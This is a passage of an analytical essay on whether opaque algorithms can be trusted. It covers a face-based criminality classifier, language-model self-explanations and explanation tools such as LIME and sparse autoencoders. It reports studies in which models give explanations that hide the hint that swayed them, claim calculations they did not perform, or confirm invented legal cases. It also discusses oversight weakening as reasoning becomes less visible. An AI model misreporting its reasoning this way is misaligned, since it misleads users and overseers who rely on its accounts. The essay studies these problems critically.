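Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair or scars. The non-criminal set was 1,126 pictures that a program gathered from the web. The other 730 served as the criminal set. Of these, 330 showed wanted suspects and came from published police notices, and a city police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang cropped every picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, removed the colour and evened out the tones.

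They then trained four kinds of classifier. The most accurate was a convolutional neural network, which scans an image for local patterns. They tested it by tenfold cross-validation, dividing the photographs into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, until each part had been the test set once. Over ten repetitions, the network labelled an average of 89.51% of the test photographs correctly. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.9540.

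The AUC, a score that Caruana and colleagues also reported for their pneumonia models, measures how often the network ranks a photograph from the criminal set above one from the other set. Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but that share also depends on the score above which the network labels someone a criminal.

AUC and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a network gives every man in the criminal set a score of 0.4 and every other man 0.3. Its AUC is a perfect 1, because every criminal scores higher than every non-criminal. But if the cutoff is 0.5, the network classifies everyone as a non-criminal, so it classifies only 1,126 of the 1,856 photographs correctly, or 61%. The gap is smaller for Wu and Zhang's network, but it still matters. An accuracy of 89.51% means about 195 mistakes across the whole set, while 95.4% would mean about 85.

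In their reply, Wu and Zhang calculate the probability that a man whom the network flags is a criminal, which neither figure gives. They assume that the network flags 89% of convicted men and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of the population are criminals. A flagged man then has a 4.39% chance of being a criminal, because non-criminals vastly outnumber criminals. They stress that they oppose any practical use of the method.

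As a further check, Wu and Zhang repeated the experiments with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random. Average accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of chance. They concluded that their original result did not come from overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its training examples. Durán counts this check among the results that made the network look reliable by most algorithmic standards.

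### Durán's charge

Durán denies that any of this justifies believing that a man is a criminal. The charge of circularity takes up one paragraph, and its argument comes to roughly this:

1. Wu and Zhang try to justify the network's outputs by its high predictive accuracy, as the AUC measures it.
2. To appeal to that accuracy is to appeal to the inner functions and properties of the network that are responsible for the outputs.
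3. Those same functions computed the outputs.
4. Justifying outputs by the functions that computed them is epistemically circular, and so is not a proper way to form a belief.
5. Therefore the functions and properties alone cannot justify the outputs. At most they indicate, in a very limited way, that the algorithm is robust.

Durán limits the charge by using the example only to contrast two modes of justification, and says that no conclusion about their relative value should follow from it. In an earlier draft, Durán introduced the example by promising to show that transparency "justifies" the belief that a suspect is a criminal. In the published chapter, the wording is "may justify". Both versions fit poorly with the argument that follows, which is that transparency doesn't help here.

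The word "alone" in the last step also limits the charge of circularity to someone who cites a network's workings and nothing else. Durán's notes on contextual transparency and on post-hoc explanations both allow for reasons that draw on knowledge from outside the algorithm. A second, simpler model or tool produces post-hoc explanations after the output. Someone defending them could argue, for instance, that the network had ignored the scientifically important aspects of the pictures.

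### Is there a circle?

Suppose a defender of transparency argues that a man is a criminal because the network computed "criminal" from the curve of his lip and the distance between his eyes. The argument is not logically circular, even though its premise only restates how the output arose, because that premise is about a computation and the conclusion is about the man. Nor is it epistemically circular, because an engineer can confirm the premise by redoing the arithmetic without believing anything about him. The argument is incomplete, because it lacks the premise that men with such faces are usually criminals. Independent evidence for that premise, if it existed, would complete the argument.

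Durán's distinction between procedural accuracy (carrying out the steps properly) and output accuracy (reaching a correct final result) describes this failure better than the word "circular" does. Durán objects that Wu and Zhang confuse the justification of a technically correct output with the justification required for believing it, and this objection would hold even if there were no circularity.

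The justification really is circular if someone trusts the functions because of their outputs. Suppose we ask her why the curve of a lip is a sign of criminality, and she replies that the network relies on it and is good at recognising criminals. If we ask how she knows the network is good at this, she replies that it relies on the real signs of criminality. She is following the same procedure as Roxanne. She could give the same replies if the network relied on the colour of the men's ties, so they are no evidence that it works.

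Wu and Zhang come close to this without quite doing it. Once they were satisfied with the accuracy of their classifiers, they asked which features "betray" a propensity for crime. A feature-selection program pointed to areas around the eyes and mouth. By the averages in their table, upper lips were about 20% more curved in the criminal set, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 23% smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were about 6% closer together. (The text of the paper swaps the first two percentages.)

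Wu and Zhang found these differences by comparing the two sets of photographs, whose labels did not come from the network, so the argument isn't circular. But the differences aren't a second, independent reason to trust the network, because they come from the same photographs and labels as its accuracy score. Wu and Zhang also report that 50 Chinese students tended to agree with the labels when they judged which of seven computer-generated composite faces looked more criminal. The students were independent of the network, but their choices show only what they thought criminals look like.

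Wu and Zhang argue mainly from the network's accuracy, which is measured by comparing its outputs with labels that the police and the web supplied before the network existed. If the labels had been unrelated to anything in the pictures, the AUC would have been close to 0.5. The test was not circular, because it could have shown the network to be wrong, just as a dipstick could have shown the gauge to be wrong.

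The second step of Durán's argument also fails here. Anyone with a list of scores and a list of labels can calculate an AUC without looking inside the network, and could do the same for a person's guesses. Durán lists "implemented metrics" among an algorithm's internal properties, which may explain the step. But in the same chapter, Durán also counts algorithmic metrics, including high accuracy, among the external indicators on which computational reliabilism rests. If measuring accuracy against outside labels were circular, Durán's own theory would lose part of its support.

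But labels can lose their independence. Suppose the police used the network to decide whom to stop, arrested some of the men, and sent the arrests back to the developers as proof the network had been right. The network's outputs would then have partly determined the labels used to check it, as if Roxanne had marked the dipstick by looking at the gauge. A weaker dependence may have existed in the original study. If a man's looks influence whether people suspect or convict him, the label "criminal" partly records a judgement about his face. A network could predict such labels well by learning people's prejudices. Wu and Zhang say unbiased training data would require correct legal decisions "independent of facial appearance", and they think well-trained experts could strive for this.

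### What the photographs measured

The classifier fails for reasons that have little to do with circularity. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that the criminal photographs came from the police and the non-criminal ones from the web, so any difference between the two sources matched the labels perfectly. They compare this with photographs in which every criminal wears a black hat and everyone else a white one. A network could score 100% on these by learning hat colour. They add that researchers had known of the general problem for a decade, since an earlier study found that standard classifiers could often identify which dataset an image came from.

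Wu and Zhang had processed the images to remove traces of particular cameras, then added random noise to cover any that were left. With the heaviest noise, the network's accuracy fell from 89.51% to 76.88%, still well above the 61% it would get by calling everyone innocent. Other classifiers, which used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes, lost little accuracy. So camera traces probably don't explain the whole result. But noise can't remove differences in how the men posed or in who they were.

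The test with random labels could have exposed a leak between the training and test photographs, but it could not show what the network was detecting. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with everything in the pictures, including where the pictures came from. Any classifier would then score about 50% on photographs it had not trained on, whatever it had learned before. The table gives the results expected under three explanations of the network's success. Wu and Zhang ran the first two tests.

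| Test on photographs held back from training | If the network only memorises its training photographs | If it detects where a photograph came from | If it detects criminality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | No better than guessing | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Random labels | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Criminals and non-criminals from one source | No better than guessing | No better than guessing | High accuracy |

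The first test counts heavily against mere memorising. Its likelihood ratio between the other two explanations is close to 1, because both predict high accuracy. Roxanne's check also had a ratio of 1, but because she never compared the gauge with anything else. Wu and Zhang did compare the network's outputs with a separate label, but that label correlated with the source of the photograph as closely as it did with crime.

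Bowyer and colleagues found an even clearer case in a later study by other researchers, which reported 97% accuracy. All of its "criminal" pictures were printed police mugshots digitised with the same model of camera. All of its "non-criminal" pictures were photographs of live people, taken with various cameras and stored in a different file format. American police take mugshots on arrest, before any trial, so the people in them weren't necessarily criminals. One of that study's authors later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract it.

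Better photographs would not settle what the label "criminal" means. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five pictures of one man: before he thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to commit one, after he commits it, while he is in prison, and after his release. A developer who labels all five criminal assumes that some people are born criminals and that it shows in their faces. Changing the label partway through assumes that forming a plan, committing a crime or being convicted changes a face. The label also depends on the law. Smoking marijuana can be a crime in one American state and legal in the next, without any difference in the smokers' faces.

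Roxanne can settle doubts about her gauge because the tank holds a definite amount of fuel, which she can measure another way. Nobody has a comparable measurement of criminality. In Wu and Zhang's data, a man could be labelled criminal because the police wanted him or because a court had convicted him. Men whose pictures came from the web were labelled non-criminal only because of that source, and nobody can verify that none of them had committed a crime. Wu and Zhang concede in their reply that treating convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight".

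Durán makes a similar objection later in the chapter, arguing that criminality is socially constructed and depends on laws and on competing theories of crime, so an accurate prediction that ignores them lacks scientific merit. This objection is stronger than the charge of circularity and doesn't depend on it. Durán also compares the network with Ptolemy's astronomy, which was accurate but wrong about how the planets move. The comparison is useful, but it also supports trusting the network within limits. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's model had good reason to believe its predictions of where a planet would appear in the sky, because people had checked them. Likewise, Wu and Zhang had good reason to believe that their network could tell which of their two sets a photograph belonged to.

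Examining what the classifiers had picked up even helped people criticise them. Wu and Zhang published composite faces for each set, and some Western readers thought the non-criminal ones were smiling faintly. That would fit the measurements, because a smile widens the mouth and so increases the angle between its corners and the nose. Wu and Zhang's Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only somewhat more relaxed faces. In reply, Wu and Zhang acknowledged that they had controlled for obvious expressions but not for faint ones. They also disclosed that the criminal photographs were all government-issued, while organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites.

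## Does a language model's own explanation support its answer?

A language model's explanation can support its answer either as an accurate report of what caused the answer or as a good argument for it. The argument is good if its premises are true and lead to the conclusion, whatever happened inside the model, so an explanation can be a good argument even if it misreports what caused the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot why it gave an answer may want the report, the argument or both.

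### A sound argument and a false report

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified stand-in for the model, in which 30 million features replace part of the original network, and mapped how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

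The map shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5, much as a person recalls an entry from an addition table. Together, the two routes give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

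When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it generated the explanation children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. They mapped the computation behind the "95" in that conversation and found the same features as before.

The explanation misreports how the model computed the answer, but it is still a sound argument for 95, and anyone can check it by hand. A faithful report would have been a weaker argument, because a reader told only that the sum was near 92 and ended in 5 could not conclude that it was 95 without also knowing that the estimate was off by less than 5.

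Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, whereas it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, whatever method resulted.

This evidence comes from one sum in one model. The mapping technique gives the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose successful cases to publish. But other models also add in unusual ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix.

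Claude's written reasoning sometimes matches its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. Claude wrote out its steps, and features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active inside it. On a harder problem that required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to that answer.

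### Does the explanation draw on the original computation?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's self-report can't reflect the process behind its answer at all. When a user asks for an explanation, the system runs the model again to predict more text. The explanation could reflect the first run only if the second run had access to facts about it, such as its activations (the numbers the network's neurons produced). Sarkar argues that it has no such access, and proposes calling these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to explain.

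The argument depends on that premise about access, which is doubtful. When a current language model generates a word, it can draw on its internal states from earlier words, including those from when it gave its answer. Information about how the answer arose may therefore be available when the model generates its explanation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses this information in its explanation.

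Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested this by giving models a hint meant to change their answers. Each model answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was, say, B. The hint always named a wrong option. The models chose that option about 22% of the time without the hint and nearly 90% of the time with it. Each model was then asked why it had chosen the option. The models come from the openly available Qwen and Llama families, and the last number in each name is its size in billions of parameters.

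| Model | Rise in how often the model chose the hinted option | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

Qwen3-8B's explanations mentioned the hint more often when its answer had not followed the hint (16.7%) than when it had (3.1%). Eftekharizadeh searched all the explanations for mentions that the automatic count had missed and found only eight, so the true rates are probably not much higher.

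Nearly all the explanations left out the hint. Mentioning it would have given the user a defeater, because the hint was an unnamed expert's opinion, a weak reason that the user could have questioned. But these were small models, and Eftekharizadeh had switched off the Qwen models' step-by-step reasoning and cut every explanation off at 48 tokens.

A model can use the hint while generating an explanation that doesn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh also looked inside the models. A model's internal state at a given word is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Eftekharizadeh found directions in this space that tracked which option the hint had named. On questions not used to find them, these directions accounted for 94 to 97% of the variation between hints.

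The next step was to erase the state's component along this direction, at the word where the model gave its answer. If the explanation depended on the hint, the erasure should push the explanation's first word towards what it would have been with a different hint. In Llama-3.2-3B it did, by 0.28% of the full effect of changing the hint. This shift was tiny but statistically clear, and larger than the shift from erasing a typical random direction.

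In a second control, which changed the verdict, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which option each hint had named, then fitted a new direction by the same procedure. This direction could not track the hints, because its labels were unrelated to them. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that erasing it produce reliably less than half of the original effect, but it produced 61 to 76%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the procedure itself, and would have appeared whether or not the explanation used the hint. In the other two models in the table, the erasure had no clear effect.

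Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanations' use of the hint is "not established", but does not rule it out. A failed control discredits only one measurement at one place in the network. The hint could still reach the explanation through other components, or in a form that no single direction captures. A fourth, smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one version of the test, which replaced the part of the state along the hint's direction instead of erasing it. But these replacements were about three times as large as those along one control direction and about twelve times as large as those along the other, and larger edits may have larger effects regardless of direction.

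### Predicting a model from its explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests with planted hints become less useful as models improve, because stronger models follow the hints less often. They start instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions.

For example, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would answer about another real patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations remove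 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from medicine and business, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, removing between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors.

But any sensible explanation might help just by giving the predictor more information. So the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations removed more errors than the replacements did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. The gap was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose own explanations removed 35.9% of errors, compared with 31.7% for the replacements. The researchers attribute the difference to privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer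 lacks. The replacements still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors into a wrong guess. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so the stated principle can't have decided its choice. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, removing 6% of the errors, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

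A high score on this test doesn't show that a model's answers are true, because an observer can predict diagnoses based on a poor clue as easily as those based on a good one.

Training can make self-reports much more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether removing it changed Qwen3-8B's answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to describe the result. On new questions, the trained copy's descriptions were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint changed about half the answers. A Llama model given the same training described Qwen3-8B's results correctly 58.1% of the time.

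The copy's advantage may come from similarity rather than from being the same model. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier version, Llama-3-8B, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while Qwen3-8B and a much larger Llama model did worse. Training the copy to explain also changes its weights but not those of the model it describes, so the two are no longer identical. The researchers recommend checking such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

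### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

An accurate report may not arise from the process it describes. The model might have learned the right description separately, as a child might recite "I'm hungry" at noon every day and usually be right. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore distinguish a report's accuracy from what they call grounding, which is whether the report arises from the process it describes.

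Researchers trained a language model to make choices for 100 invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines according to five hidden weights on features such as noise and price. The weights were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense, and its training examples showed only which machine to choose. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature.

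After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the implied ones. By step 3,000, the correlation between reported and implied weights had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Accurate self-reports emerged only in the largest model of the family, with 32 billion parameters. In two smaller models, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices.

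Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether the accurate reports were grounded. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how much choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of the network. On this measure, where 1 would mean an identical pattern, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The measure didn't require anyone to read the reports, but the two groups overlapped, so it can't reliably classify a single model. The researchers suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one whose reports are right but don't come from the process they describe.

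Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found the same problem in a simpler task. They trained models to report how active a particular neuron was at a given word. After ordinary training, which rewards correct reports, the models were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model processed the text, reports about neurons in the later layers mostly did not follow the new value. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other signals that usually accompany it. Someone could similarly guess an outdoor thermometer's reading from how cold the air feels. The guess would usually be right, but it would be wrong if someone warmed the bulb by hand.

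Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. They largely fixed it by including overwritten values in training, so that a model had to use the neuron itself to get the right answer. This also improved the models' reports on unfamiliar text, where other signals are less reliable. But the ability didn't carry over to neurons or layers that weren't used in training.

Some reports do depend on the internal state they describe. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with ten marked words. In some runs, they injected a concept at one of these words by adding a pattern that normally goes with that concept to the model's activations, leaving the text unchanged. The model had to name the affected word or answer "none". The researchers first selected the concepts that the models located best. With these concepts, three models picked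 the right word 44 to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten. When there was no injection, they correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89% of runs. The researchers also identified a few components that carry the location into the answer. Redirecting one or two of these towards a different word usually made the model name that word instead.

Critics doubt that such results show much self-knowledge. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a model may only be detecting that something is unusual, since models can't reliably distinguish changes to their internal states from changes to their input. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the change causes the model's report and the model does more than translate the change directly into an answer.

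A model's report can be accurate without coming from the internal state it describes, and a report that does come from that state can still misdescribe it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into models that process both images and text. In some conditions, the models frequently described the injected concept as something visible in the picture.

### When does relying on a self-report become circular?

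Sarkar describes New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It answered that the cases were real and could be found in the legal databases LexisNexis and Westlaw.

The lawyers checked the chatbot's citations by asking the chatbot, like the driver who checked her fuel gauge only against its own readings. Suppose a chatbot confirms 95% of the real cases it cites and 90% of the invented ones. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which raises the probability that a case is real from 50% to just over 51%. A Westlaw search would have shown whether the cases existed.

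But a model's statements about its own accuracy can sometimes be useful evidence. If tests against a legal database showed that the chatbot confirmed 95% of real cases and only 5% of invented ones, a confirmation would be 19 times as likely for a real case as for an invented one, and it would raise the probability that a case is real from 50% to 95%. Relying on the confirmation would not be circular, because the evidence that it is reliable would come from the database. It is unclear how well models do on such tests. Eftekharizadeh cites earlier research in which models were reasonably good at estimating whether they knew an answer, while Mayne and colleagues describe the overall evidence as inconsistent.

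A model's explanation of what caused its answer can also pass a test that doesn't assume the explanation is true. Suppose a model chooses B and its explanation attributes the choice to a hint. A researcher deletes the hint and runs the question again. If the model now chooses C, the result supports the explanation, but if it still chooses B, the explanation was probably wrong.

Passing this test supports the claim about why the model chose B, but doesn't by itself support B. Whether the hint is good evidence for B depends on where it came from, as with the ruler in the mole photographs. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, hints always pointed to a wrong option, so an accurate report that the model chose its answer because of the hint would have been a reason to reject that answer.

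Comparing a model's reports with its behaviour shows whether the reports have been accurate so far, but not whether they will be accurate in new situations. Tang and colleagues' models would have passed this test on familiar text. Overwriting the neuron showed that the accuracy of their reports depended on other signals continuing to correlate with the neuron, so a user would have reason to worry about any setting where that correlation might fail.

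Readers don't need such a test if the self-report is an argument they can check in full. Someone who adds 36 and 59, carrying the 1, is justified in believing that the sum is 95. This justification doesn't depend on the model's authority, because the same steps would support the answer equally well if they came from a teacher or a scrap of paper instead of Claude.

Most arguments are only partly like this. A chatbot might recommend a drug because it lowers blood pressure, because the patient's blood pressure is high, and because a large trial found few side effects. A doctor can measure the blood pressure and look up the trial. Until she does, she is relying on the chatbot for those premises, and the argument supports its conclusion only as far as the chatbot is reliable about such facts. If she trusts it about the trial only because its recommendations sound well informed, her reasoning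 is circular, as in the fuel gauge example.

An argument that sounds convincing gives little support, because a model can often produce one for a false answer too. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the models had to explain a wrong option every time. If a model would write an equally persuasive case for B whether or not B was true, the persuasiveness has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence for B. Checking the steps helps more, because a case for a false answer must contain a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) warns that false but convincing explanations can lead people to place unsupported confidence in AI. Sarkar adds that, according to research in social psychology, even irrelevant information can make a message more persuasive.

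Even so, Sarkar thinks self-reports can be useful if designers present them differently. When a user asks for an explanation, the system could state that it cannot explain its own behaviour and then give arguments for and against its answer. The user would treat these as arguments about the answer, not as a report of how the model reached it. The proposed disclaimer looks too sweeping in light of later experiments, which found that some self-reports do contain information about the model. But a reader who sees the best case for each of two answers can compare them, and may notice a weak premise that a single confident explanation would have hidden.

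### If models write down less of their reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Unlike an explanation that a user requests afterwards, these steps can help cause the answer, because the model generates it from everything written so far. The steps can also be misleading, as the cosine problem showed.

*Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assesses how people's ability to audit and monitor AI systems is likely to change. It is based partly on 25 interviews with experts. In December 2026 the institute reported that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

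If an answer comes with an argument that readers can check, it may matter little whether the argument follows the steps the model took. A model that works out a sum or a proof without writing anything down can still produce steps afterwards, and readers can check those just as well.

The loss is greater when no such argument is available. A model might estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack by weighing dozens of small clues, with no short derivation to follow. A doctor judging the estimate may want to know which clues mattered, and a chain of thought sometimes mentions them. Without one, she would have to rely more on explanations the model generates afterwards, or on measurements of its internal states. So far, experiments linking a model's reports to its internal states mostly concern things like the activity of one neuron or the location of one injected concept. Explaining a risk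 estimate would require accurate reports about many clues and how they combined.

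## Who checks the tool that explains the model?

Researchers need tools to find out what happens inside a model, and those tools can misdescribe it. A user who can't follow the model often can't tell whether the tool's description is right. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use this problem to argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in an opaque algorithm.

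### The regress argument

Durán and Jongsma call the algorithm A, the tool P and the user S. In their example, A sorts pictures of moles into types such as melanoma, and P relates a mole's size, shape and colour to A's outputs. Their argument comes to this:

1. S can't survey A, so someone supplies P to make A's workings visible.
2. P produces something S can follow, such as a heatmap or a decision tree, and S comes to believe that it shows how A works.
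3. S is justified in this belief only if S has reason to think that P represents A correctly.
4. For all S knows, P is as opaque as A. It might ignore variables that matter, or group cases in a biased way.
5. So someone must first show that P is transparent, and the problem has moved from A to P.

Durán and Jongsma stop there, but any tool that made P transparent would raise the same problem, and so would the next one.

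This regress differs from the circularity that Durán alleges. In a circle, the support for a source leads back to that source, as when Roxanne checked her fuel gauge against its own readings, and independent evidence breaks the circle. A regress never leads back, so even if every tool were independent of the one before it, S would still lack a reason to trust the latest. The regress ends only at something S can trust without first making it transparent.

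Step 5 rules that out by assuming that only transparency could justify trust in P. The argument therefore works against someone who shares that assumption. Anyone who accepts other grounds for trust can test P. A nurse trusts a thermometer because somebody compared it with an accurate one, even if she has no idea how it works.

The fourth step also confuses S not knowing how P works with S not knowing whether P describes A accurately. For example, LIME, the tool that exposed the husky classifier's reliance on snow, uses a method that is easy to understand, but its explanations can still be wrong.

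### How LIME works

LIME has to run A many times to explain an output. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, it first divides the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of a photograph. It then makes altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed or greyed out, and records A's output for each copy. One of their timing tests used 5,000 copies.

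Next, LIME looks for a simple formula that imitates A on these copies. The formula gives each part a weight and adds up the weights of the parts that are present. LIME limits the number of parts, to ten in one image example, and chooses the weights that minimise the sum, over all copies, of

closeness × (A's probability − the formula's value)²

Closeness measures how similar a copy is to the original, so copies with little removed count most. The resulting weights are the explanation.

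Suppose a mole classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if a photograph shows an irregular border, a ruler or both, and 0.1 if it shows neither. LIME takes a photograph that shows both and makes three more versions by hiding the border, the ruler or both. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting linear formula is 0.3, plus 0.4 if the border is visible, plus 0.4 if the ruler is visible.

| Visible in the photograph | Classifier's probability | LIME's formula |
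|---|---|---|
| Border and ruler | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Border only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ruler only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The formula correctly picks out the border and the ruler. But a user who sees a weight of 0.4 on the ruler would expect covering the ruler to lower the probability by 0.4. The probability doesn't fall at all, because the border alone is enough, and no weighted sum can represent a case where either feature is enough.

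Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. If A is far from a weighted sum even for inputs close to the original, LIME may be unable to produce a faithful explanation. The parts can also be unsuitable. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no selection of patches can explain why. LIME can at least warn the user by measuring how badly its formula fits the copies, and here the formula is off by 0.2 every time. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation? (2019)* adds that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

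### Can a wrong explanation be a good one?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that every post-hoc explanation of a model must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use it and discard the model. Rudin concludes that if the explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, users can't trust it, and so can't trust the original model.

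That conclusion is too strong if someone has measured the errors. In the clinic example, 100 of the 200 flags came from an irregular border, and 80 of those were true, so a correct trace to the border raised the probability of cancer from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose the tool mistakes a border for another cause in one case in ten, and another cause for a border equally often, for true and false flags alike. A report of a border then raises the probability to 0.74, which is still useful. If the tool's 20 mistakes were instead all false flags that a ruler caused and the tool traced to a border, the probability would be only 0.67. Both tools are right 90% of the time, so a user needs to know which kinds of cases a tool gets wrong as well as how often it is wrong.

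Rudin's other objection is that P can match A's outputs while using different features. The example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's predictions, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features like age and criminal history, which correlate with race. An imitation could then use race to reproduce COMPAS's predictions even though COMPAS doesn't use it. LIME is less prone to this mistake because it changes A's inputs and records the effect, and changing race has no effect if race isn't an input.

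Rudin proposes building models that people can read directly, like the pneumonia model with a graph for each feature. This removes P, which ends the regress. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Nobody has a comparable replacement for a large language model.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc explanations by comparing them with idealised models in science. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by ignoring the space its molecules take up and the attraction between them. The law is still roughly accurate in many conditions, and a student who learns it understands something about gases. Fleisher grants that LIME's formula computes something different from A and sometimes gives a different output, but argues that it can still provide real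 understanding, because setting minor influences to zero helps people see the important ones.

The comparison shows that a false explanation can be good, but not that any particular explanation is good. Physicists trust the gas law because they have measured real gases and know where the law is inaccurate. The defence of LIME and similar tools also depends on testing. Fleisher accepts the same standard for these tools and concedes that they don't meet it in many current uses.

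### Tests with a known answer

One way to test an explanation tool is to apply it to a model whose workings people already know. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their tool, LIME, on two kinds of readable classifier trained to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative. They limited each classifier to ten words per review, so they knew which words had mattered. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them.

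This is good evidence about small, readable classifiers. One of the two kinds was a weighted sum of words passed through a fixed curve, which is close to the form of LIME's explanations. But a neural network might combine words in ways that LIME can't represent.

Researchers have run the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding a few patterns from a long list. Researchers hope each pattern on the list is a feature the model uses. But they don't know a language model's true features, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns. Each activation combined about 20 patterns, and some patterns were much more common than others, as in real models.

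Researchers tested four leading designs. All four rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variation. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true patterns, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. In an easier version of the test, where every pattern was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%, while another found 3 of the 3,200.

Common patterns contribute most to the total, so an autoencoder can score well without finding the rare ones. Without the answer key, 71% might have looked like success. Missing rare patterns matters if someone is searching a model for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

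### Predicting what a change will do

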